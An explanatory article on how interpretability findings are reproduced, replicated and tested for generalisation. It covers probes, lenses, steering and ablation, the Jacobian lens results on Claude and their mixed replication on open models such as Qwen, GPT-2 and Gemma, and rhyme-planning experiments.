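# Replicating interpretability findings across labs, and the controls for tracing concepts across languages

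## What is a concept trace, and what counts as replicating one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In much of that work, researchers look for concepts, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for things such as dogs, France, or refusing a request. A concept trace is an account of where such a pattern appears while a model processes a text and how the model uses it. Replicating a trace means that other people test whether the account is right.

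### Inside a language model

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte, and it often includes the space before a word. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for one position in the text

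new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to choose the next token.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of them, but they come as vectors with thousands of unlabeled entries. Most researchers work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and they call such a direction a feature. If v is the unit vector in the "dog" direction and h is the residual stream at some position, the dot product h·v measures how much "dog" there is in h.

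### Reading a concept and writing one

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) surveys the common tools for finding such directions. The simplest is the probe, which can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. A researcher records activations on a set of sentences about dogs and a set about other things, then trains a small classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's weights give the direction.

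Lenses need no labelled examples because they use the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In early layers the list is often gibberish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which was meant to fix this. It first maps the intermediate vector to the final layer by its average causal effect, then applies the unembedding. In their basic versions, both lenses give one direction per token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own.

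A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations alone. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary with more features than the activation has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Someone then has to name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a related dictionary that reads one layer and predicts what that layer and later ones compute. Researchers can use it to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

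All of these methods read activations. Writing means changing them while the model runs and watching the output. Steering adds a chosen direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the direction, leaving h − (h·v)v, or replaces a whole component's output with zeros or with its average. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the input is "Paris is in" on the first run and "Rome is in" on the second. Copying the output of one feed-forward block from the first run into the second changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". A coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two directions, such as "dog" and "cat", and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

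### What each kind of evidence can support

A readout by itself shows a correlation. Suppose a probe identifies sentences about dogs almost perfectly. The probe may be detecting mentions of leashes and vets, which are also common in those sentences. Or it may be detecting information about dogs that no later layer uses. Ferrando and colleagues stress that high accuracy is no evidence that the model relies on the information.

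A probe on a network that has learned nothing can still classify inputs better than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which the standard statistical methods of the time found apparently meaningful responses in a dead fish. The paper tests BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe on the model's activations could still tell positive from negative film-review sentences better than chance, probably because different words produce different vectors even in a random network, and a classifier can use those differences.

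The J-lens is a partial exception because it is built from causal effects. But those effects are averaged over a thousand prompts, so a high rank for "dog" on one prompt does not show that "dog" had any causal effect there.

An intervention supports a stronger claim than decoding does. If adding v makes the model write about dogs, then a change at that point in the network does influence the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses,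 the researcher may say that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the test. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on new kinds of prompt.

Interventions can also mislead because a large push, or setting a component to zero, may put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Its behavior there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. One check is a sham intervention, a push of the same size in the same place along a direction that should not matter. If the sham disturbs the output just as much, the effect is not specific to v. Ablation can also make a component the model normally uses appear unused, because other pathways may compensate for its loss. Patching a few directions can also activate a pathway that was dormant on the original prompt, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes,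 and the researcher then credits the model with a mechanism it was not using.

Steering can also be close to circular when the direction comes from a lens. The lens direction for the token "dog" tends, by construction, to make the model say "dog", so getting "dog" after adding it shows little. A better test would use a prompt that describes a dog without naming it and asks what noise the animal makes. If swapping the "dog" direction for the "cat" direction changes the answer from "bark" to "meow", some later step of the computation has used the concept.

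Analysts' choices also affect the findings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the components behind one grammatical task and found that two defensible choices of settings led to different conclusions 73.2% of the time.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation tests

Because a study can go wrong in so many ways, a single one is weak evidence, and peer review doesn't reliably catch the errors. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that their results weren't comparable because their methods differed.

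Other sciences have thought longer about how to check a finding, but they do not agree on the terms. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls a result reproducible if the same data and code produce it again, replicable if a new study of the same question with new data agrees with it, and generalisable if it also holds in other contexts or populations. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery had adopted the first two terms with their meanings reversed, so readers of machine-learning papers have to check which sense the writer intends.

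The natural way to classify repeat studies in interpretability is by the model they use. Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data and model. Replication means testing the claim on the original model with independently written code or new data. A generalisation test uses a different model or a different tool.

In a hypothetical example, a paper claims that direction v in layer 20 of model M represents "dog". Its evidence is that the activation along v is high on 90 of 100 passages about dogs, and that steering with v makes the model mention dogs on 80 of 100 neutral prompts.

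To reproduce the claim, a second team runs the first team's code on the same passages and prompts in M. It should get 90 and 80, allowing for some randomness in the model's output. A different result suggests a bug, a missing detail or a misreported number. Even if the results match, the passages may have been poorly chosen. If all of them concerned household pets, v might mean "pet".

To replicate it, the second team keeps M and v but writes its own code and collects its own passages, some about dogs and others about cats, wolves and hot dogs. If v's reading is as strong on the passages about cats as on those about dogs, the claim is wrong, even if the team reproduces the original figures exactly.

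To test generalisation, the team might use another model, N. It cannot reuse v, because N's residual stream may have a different number of dimensions and its coordinates have no fixed relation to M's. The team has to derive a new direction in N by the same method and check whether it behaves as v did. Alternatively, the team might stay with M and look for "dog" with an SAE instead of the lens the first team used, but then a failure could be due to the SAE.

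Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, distinguish replications from generalisation tests by asking, regardless of procedure, whether a negative result would make you lose confidence in the original claim. If it wouldn't, the study is a generalisation test. Their example is Otto Loewi's discovery that the vagus nerve acts on a frog's heart by releasing a chemical. Several attempts to repeat the experiment failed, including Loewi's own, but they turned out to be testing something other than the original claim. The original experiment used winter frogs, and in summer a frog's heart responds so differently to the chemical that the effect is far harder to show.

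### When the original model is closed

Many of the most capable models are closed, so outsiders can send them text and get text back but cannot see or alter their activations. Outsiders can study activations in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic released code for the core J-lens methods and helped set up an interactive demonstration on open-weight models. An outside lab therefore has the code but normally not the model used for the published results, so it can only test whether the findings generalise to another model.

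A failed replication does not by itself refute the original finding, because the second model may be too small to have the concept or may represent it somewhere else. The location can differ even between near-identical models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared versions of Pythia-14M, a very small open model, that shared an architecture, training data and training settings and differed only in their random starting point. They learned to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words along a similar course, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers. A lab that checked only the layer identified in the first study could have reported a failure. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no settled rule for when a finding in one model should carry over to another.

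If another lab finds a well-behaved "dog" direction in N, it becomes more believable that M has one too, but the figures of 90 and 80 remain unchecked. A bug could have inflated both figures even if the phenomenon is real.

How much a failed replication counts against a claim depends on how broad the claim is. Failing to find a dog direction in model N, however many times, doesn't refute the claim that model M has one, but it does count against the claim that language models have them. Interpretability papers often make the broader kind of claim after studying only a few models; the J-lens paper, for example, has "in Language Models" in its title. Nosek and Errington describe how a claim can be narrowed to fewer conditions after each failed test, until nobody has a reason to care about it.

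### One meaning, many tokens

The word "means" is another weakness in the imagined claim. A person recognizes "Dog", "DOG" and " dog" with a leading space as the same word, and "chien" as that word in French, but to a language model they are typically different tokens or sequences of tokens. When each is a single token, each has its own vocabulary entry and unembedding weights, and a lens assigns each its own direction. A word's surface form is the exact characters used to write it. The first three are typographical variants, which are different surface forms of one word in one language, while "chien" shares only the meaning.

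A direction should be labelled "dog" only if it responds to the animal in any language or spelling and does not respond to "dogma", which shares only the letters. A direction that responds strongly to "Dog" and " dog" but not to "chien" follows an English word, and one that responds equally to "chien", "chat" and "fromage" probably follows French. Adding the direction to the model's activations in the middle of a French story should also produce "chien". If it produces "dog" instead, the direction probably represents a word to be said more than an idea. Vocabularies differ between models, so "chien" may be one token in one model and two in another, and a lab that repeats the test on a different model may find that the same list of words is no longer an equivalent test.

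## What happened when other groups repeated the Jacobian lens experiments?

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in July 2026 with results from its closed Claude models. Other people, including one team that saw an early draft, tried it on open-weight models ranging from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to a Qwen model with 397 billion. These were all strictly generalisation tests, though some testers called them replications. Some of Anthropic's results carried over, some were weak or ambiguous, and several failed, though not every failure concerned something Anthropic had claimed.

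### From an averaged Jacobian to a list of words

Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position, a vector of d numbers. Changing h slightly shifts the final-layer vector at that position and, because attention carries information forward, those at later positions. For small changes, the shift is proportional to the change in h, and a d × d matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit change in the j-th number of h.

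On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt happened to need the word for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* isolates the general tendency by averaging:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over many prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own Jacobian, J, which Anthropic averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens by default. In its tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, even 10 sequences were enough to outperform the logit lens. Including effects on later positions as well as the current one matters because a concept in a model's middle layers may only affect what the model says several words later.

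To read an activation, the researcher computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

J maps h into the final layer's coordinates, norm is the model's last rescaling step, W_U is the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Each token's direction v at that layer is its row of the matrix W_U J. Apart from the effect of the rescaling, the token's score is the dot product h·v. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which builds on the method, also describes v as the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest across contexts.

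### Swapping two concepts

Directions for different tokens can overlap, which complicates any attempt to replace one concept with another. Take a two-dimensional example in which the direction for "spider" is v_s = (1, 0), the direction for "ant" is v_t = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is h = (3, 0.8). The dot product h·v_s is 3, but part of that comes from the "ant" in h, since v_t also points partly along the first axis. The swap therefore begins by finding the amounts of the two directions that add up to h:

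2.4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 0.8)

So the coordinates are c = (2.4, 1). Exchanging them gives σ(c) = (1, 2.4), and the patched activation is

1 × (1, 0) + 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.44, 1.92)

In a real model h has thousands of dimensions, and two directions can't account for all of it. The general formulas are

c = V⁺h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V is the matrix with v_s and v_t as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which finds the best-fitting amounts. Any part of h outside the plane of the two directions stays as it was. Anthropic's researchers sometimes doubled the change. In the example, doubling would give coordinates of (−0.4, 3.8), so a double-strength swap overshoots and leaves the activation with less than no "spider".

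### What Anthropic found in Claude

In the simplest experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and when they swapped it with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This test is nearly circular, for the same reason that steering with a lens direction is.

Two-hop questions avoid the problem. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model that works in two steps has to get to "spider" first, and that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Anthropic's researchers ran 50 such questions, replacing the intermediate word with a random one from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the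 smallest of the three Claude models they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Replacing an intermediate concept, such as "spider" with "ant", took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than replacing the answer directly, such as 8 with 6. This would be expected if the model settles on the animal before it retrieves the number of legs. It also counts against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some "8", so that swapping in "ant" also adds some "6". If that explained the effect, both swaps should start working at the same depth.

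The researchers also built directions for the intermediates without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could rebuild, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials on 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. So the lens seems to pick out the part of a concept that these questions depend on.

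Another experiment used one swap for many questions. If different computations in the model share a single representation of France, then replacing it with China's should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Anthropic tried sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never worked. Failures clustered where the original concept had only a weak reading in the lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its directions for numbers may not line up with the number tokens. A group that tested only number words at normal strength would have seen every swap fail, even on the original model.

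Two further demonstrations each used a single prompt. When Sonnet 4.5 was given "The soldier marched into the night" as the first line of a couplet, the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, well before the model wrote the word. After "fight" was swapped for "light" in the lens, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers.

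To compare lenses more systematically, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The sets covered two-hop facts, word associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyme and typos. The J-lens recovered the intermediate more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though its advantage was modest on two-hop facts and word associations.

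### The Qwen results

Anthropic sent an early draft to Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and asked for a public review. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) includes experiments that Nanda ran with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They averaged Jacobians over 25 prompts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens of each because the vectors there were unusually long. Qwen is a weaker model, so they had to write new test questions that it could answer without writing out its reasoning. They also ran a brief trial on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with only four prompts. It gave reasonable scores, but they didn't check it closely.

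| Experiment | Outcome on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item after a swap | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying unrelated text | Moderate success |
| Layers falling into blocks | Similar blocks, less clean |
| Multilingual prompts | Held, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Held |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
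| Two-hop facts | Ambiguous |
| Rhyme planning | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The favourable verdict on the word-association test is a judgement call. The test was very hard because it accepted only one correct word per prompt, and Nanda looked through examples and saw relevant words ranking well above the rest. The verdict may well be right, but someone reached it after seeing the scores, and a less sympathetic reader could have called the same result a failure.

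In two-hop recall, swapping the intermediate shifted Qwen's answers, which at first looked like a weak success, but the team's baseline of swapping the answer itself worked better throughout. Nanda's explanation uses prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model could find France and then look up its capital. Or it could work out in parallel that the topic is something French and that the answer should be a capital city, and add the two together to get Paris. In the second case, "France" and "Paris" share a large "French" component, so swapping "France" for another country changes the answer even though the model never used France as a step.

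Anthropic's timing result is evidence against this for Claude, because the intermediate affected the output at layers where the answer did not yet. The two swaps were about equally effective in some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris. If so, the experiment can't distinguish the two routes or show whether Qwen reasons in two steps on harder questions.

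The review suggests a mistake by the experimenters or a less capable model as possible causes of the rhyme and arithmetic failures. Tokenisation could also have caused the arithmetic failure. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into single digits, and in such a model "42" has no lens direction of its own. If Qwen's tokeniser does this, the lens would have trouble showing 42 even if the model had computed it.

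Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. Anthropic, which published the review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), more modestly described an independent replication of "some of our findings". The narrower wording fits the results better. The two examples that failed on Qwen, rhyme and arithmetic, were ones Nanda had found especially convincing in Claude. The lens's ability to find an unspoken concept behind a typo or a foreign-language prompt held up best, though the multilingual readings have problems of their own. The Qwen work gives much less support to the idea that the lens can follow reasoning from one step to the next.

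The team's follow-up work on the same model shows that a lens can give a correct reading without finding the direction the model uses in its computation. When Qwen had to find the least common multiple of two numbers, "gcd", for greatest common divisor, ranked high in the lens. This fits the arithmetic, since the least common multiple is the product of the numbers divided by their greatest common divisor. But the lens direction for "gcd" did not affect the answer. The researchers then averaged activations to make directions for particular values of the divisor. For 27 and 90, swapping the value 9 for 3 changed the answer from 270 to 810, which is 27 × 90 ÷ 3. So a failed swap along a lens direction doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, or even that the lens reading was wrong.

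### The failure on GPT-2

The most negative result comes from a self-described beginner who wrote the code with AI help and tested the lens on two old OpenAI models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The test used 60 prompts and measured how high the J-lens and the logit lens each ranked, at each layer, the token that the model went on to predict. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at one of 23 layers, by a single place at around rank 220.

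The J-lens did much worse than the logit lens. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked the right token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd throughout. The J-lens also did worse when the tester looked at the tokens up to five places further on, which seems a fairer test for a lens that averages over future positions.

The tester made two good checks for a coding error, the obvious possible explanation. With the identity matrix in place of J, the code gave exactly the same output as the logit lens, as it should. When the tester nudged the real network, the measured shift matched the computed Jacobian to within about one part in a million. These checks make a mistake in the basic calculation unlikely, but they can't show whether the averaging was sensible. The first lens used only 30 sequences, and refitting it on 150 changed little.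 Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. The J-lens still lost everywhere, but the improvement shows how much such details can matter.

The tester also found that a lens can score well on this measure by favoring commas and common words, whatever the text is about. This is because both lenses end by adding a fixed bias to each token's score. The biases are the same for both lenses, and in GPT-2 they correlate with how common the token is (r = 0.656). When the tester subtracted them, the logit lens's typical rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, so the logit lens still did better.

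In another variant, the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, and the J-lens then won on rank at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this version put only nine different tokens in first place, all of them filler, so it would have been a mistake to call the result a success from the ranks alone.

The GPT-2 result doesn't test Anthropic's main claim, that the lens reveals concepts a model uses without saying them, because it measures how well the lens recovers the next token. On the question about the animal that spins webs, a lens scores well if it shows "8" in the middle layers but badly if it shows "spider". The result also matches Anthropic's own comparison on Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens agreed with that model's next-token predictions less well than either of its rivals did, which Anthropic's researchers called "a feature rather than a defect".

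That defence is fair, but a lens that predicts the output poorly still needs to pass some other test. On Claude, the Jacobian lens did, by finding known intermediates and changing answers. Nobody in this exchange ran such a test on GPT-2, and GPT-2 small may not be able to answer many two-hop questions. The result does weaken a secondary claim, that the logit lens fails in early layers because the coordinates change and that J corrects for this. On GPT-2, which earlier research had found unusually well suited to the logit lens, the correction made the readings worse at predicting the output, the only task measured.

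### Other open models

A model with a few billion parameters seems to be large enough to show the basic effect. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google with 34 layers. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The experiment covered one prompt and did not include a swap to test whether the model used the word.

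*JLence*, a code repository with a write-up, is a broader replication. Its author rebuilt the method from a description and ran it on a Mac, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The write-up lists five of six findings as reproduced, but it mostly compares its results with an earlier blog post by Nikolenko that reported results for small models. Several of the close numerical matches are with that post rather than with Anthropic's paper.

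One of the five questions asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" just below it. That was six layers before the logit lens found "Paris". The question has the same weakness as the two-hop questions on Qwen. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model could reach the answer by association without looking up the capital of France.

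The France-to-China swap is stronger evidence, because on the models tested one swap pushed the capital, language, continent and currency towards the Chinese answers. The author also applied it to questions about Germany, which it should not affect. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave Berlin as the capital, but on the 1.5-billion model the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. Without the Germany questions, the result on Gemma 2 9B would have looked like the best of the three. The swap gave "Beijing" a probability of 0.72 there as the capital of Germany, higher than the 0.42 it achieved for France. The author concludes that the edit on Gemma means "European country to China".

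*JLence* marks only the selectivity finding as failed. Anthropic's researchers had swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Sonnet 4.5 while the model worked on a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers took this as a sign that the model uses lens directions for deliberate tasks but not for routine ones. In *JLence*, the same kind of swap also changed the continuation to French.

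Removing lens directions altogether gave no clearer sign of selectivity. On Gemma 2 9B, it cut performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions as a control cut it by 31.8%. On routine tasks, the control did more damage than removing lens directions, 42.9% against 17.4%. The author suspects that selectivity appears only in much larger models. But the Gemma test also removed a fixed set of 40 directions, while Anthropic chose the most active ones separately at every position. Because both the model and the procedure changed, the comparison can't show which was responsible for the different results.

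*JLence* also bears on the GPT-2 dispute because it reports how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens tied with or beat the J-lens in the middle layers. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens was ahead, with 10.7% agreement at layer 19 against 2.7% for the logit lens. The J-lens also led in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B. Its advantage doesn't simply grow with model size, since it came last again on Sonnet 4.5, which is presumably far larger than any of these models. How well a lens predicts the next token is a poor guide to whether it finds intermediates.

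Other researchers have started to use the J-lens as a standard tool. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to describe directions in a model by listing the tokens whose lens vectors lie closest to each one. Such work assumes the lens's readings are right, so it adds little evidence that they are. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines the averaging step. It computes Jacobians for individual tokens in four open models, on 96 prompts that include Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, mathematics and dialogue, and compares them with their mean. This comparison matters because every result here depends on the average being a fair summary of what happens on particular texts.

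### Do the layers form three blocks?

Anthropic also claimed that lens directions do their work in a distinct middle region of the network. To find its edges, the researchers made a table for each layer of how similar every token's direction is to every other token's. They then compared the tables of different layers, using a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). If K_A and K_B are the tables for two layers, after centering, then

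CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖K‖ is the overall size of a table. The score is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern. Because it uses only relations between directions, rotating a whole layer's coordinates makes no difference. In Sonnet 4.5 the scores formed three blocks, covering roughly the first third of the layers, a long middle stretch, and the last few.

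In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that only Sonnet 4.5 visibly shows a sharp division of layers into three blocks. He notes that Anthropic itself says the transitions are more gradual in some models and that showing only a sample of layers exaggerates the sharpness. He also cites an early analysis of open models by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, who apparently used Anthropic's code. It shows no sharp division into three, and some of the models seem to have too many blocks. Hoel cautions that this analysis is not his own and is not an exact replication.

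Hoel thinks the blocks matter because the method doesn't guarantee them. Anthropic calculates J separately for each layer, so the calculation doesn't require a long run of layers to share one geometry. This is mostly right, though neighboring layers tend to look alike in any transformer because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The blocks' sharp edges are therefore more informative than the similarity within them, and the open models seem to lack those edges.

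The other open-model results are mixed. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands, with two or three of them making up the middle region, which supports Hoel. In *J-space, open models*, Elie found an input block, a long middle block and a small output block in Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Elie, who is not a specialist in the field, warns readers that an AI agent designed and ran most of the experiments. Still, the measurement seems stable. Two separate fits of the lens on the same model had a similarity of about 0.997, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for different models at matching depths. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports a related kind of agreement between language and vision models, whose lens vectors match approximately after a rotation.

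Hoel's objection mainly weakens the claim that language models in general have a region with clear borders. It matters less for the swap results, which need only some range of layers where swaps work. Anthropic's researchers had also worried that the first boundary might be an artefact of the lens, so they ran a test that didn't use it. They fed Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two country names in place of one, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they jumped to one country or the other. This is good evidence for a real change at that depth in Sonnet 4.5, and the test would be worth repeating on the open models where the blocks look blurred.

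A related claim, that the middle layers hold information ready for later use, depends partly on the length of the text. Elie measured how strongly a small change in a middle layer affected the output many tokens later. In one Qwen model, the effect after 96 tokens was 56% of the effect after 12 tokens in 128-token sequences, the length Anthropic used for its lens, and 26% in 4,096-token sequences. The lens directions hardly changed, with correlations of 0.996 and 0.987 between the fits on short and long sequences in the two models tested. Text length therefore probably matters little for the word lists, but it does affect estimates of how long a concept stays influential.

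## Do Claude's rhyme planning and introspection appear in open models?

The rhyme test that failed on Qwen is part of a longer dispute. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks the last word of a rhyming line before writing the line. Later that year, Lindsey reported that some Claude models can notice when a researcher inserts a concept into their activations. Claude models are closed, so other researchers have looked for the same abilities in open models. They have reproduced parts of the planning result, mostly in larger models, but no study has reproduced all of it. The evidence for introspection in open models is weaker, and simpler explanations may account for much of it.

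### The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model could improvise a rhyming line, writing it word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. It could also plan the line, choosing the last word early and then picking the other words to lead up to it. The finished poem might be the same either way, so telling the two apart requires looking inside the model.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the Haiku experiment before trying to repeat it on open models. The main prompt was the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Haiku completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features and used it to draw attribution graphs. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the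 second.

The researchers then suppressed those features and injected one for "green" from another poem, one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a feature for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the rest of the line. Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison with a starving animal. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call this backward planning, where the intended last word shapes the words before it. The other part of planning is forward planning, where an early representation of the last word later causes the model to write it.

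The evidence was limited even for Haiku. The comparison of positions used a single poem, and the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT had missed some features or Haiku doesn't always plan.

### The same experiment on small open models

Jacopin split the Haiku result into three claims:

- The intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the newline before the line.
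- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

A model that improvises its rhymes could also have a single position where intervening changes the rhyme. Intervening just before the rhyme would change it whether or not the model had planned ahead, so evidence of planning has to come from interventions at the newline.

The tests covered four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme sound. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final rhyme. In one, the third line ended in "about", and Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme while injecting one for "around". The tests applied these interventions at every position in the prompt, at eight strengths.

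Each of the seven combinations had exactly one effective position. It was the last token of the prompt in six of them and the second-to-last in the seventh, and it was never a newline. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected feature. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and that effect was always strongest at the final token.

The size of the effect varied enormously:

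| Model | CLT features | Poem's rhyme | Highest probability of injected word | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 0.482 | 9,974,880× |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 0.853 | 806,260× |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0091 | 33,860× |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.0000045 | 157× |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.0000018 | 16.4× |
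| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0000015 | 5.4× |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000082 | 3.8× |

Only the interventions on Gemma and Llama were strong enough to change what the model would normally write. After a 33,860-fold increase, the injected word's probability was still below 1%.

A reviewer of an earlier version objected that any intervention might have its largest effect at the final token, because that position has the most direct route to the output. Jacopin tested this by injecting random features and measuring how much each one raised the probability of the token it promotes most. On Gemma, all ten random features also had their largest effect at the final position, so the location isn't specific to rhyme. But no random feature gave its token a probability above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the rhyme feature. The rhyme features therefore do have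 a specific effect on Gemma, but it occurs at a position where a model that plans its rhymes and one that improvises them would respond the same way.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model little to plan. In another experiment, Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline before the fourth line, intervened there, and let the models write the whole line. Gemma began 703 of 720 lines with the injected word, "around", but the end rhyme didn't change to match. A typical line, "Around the town, she went about", still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

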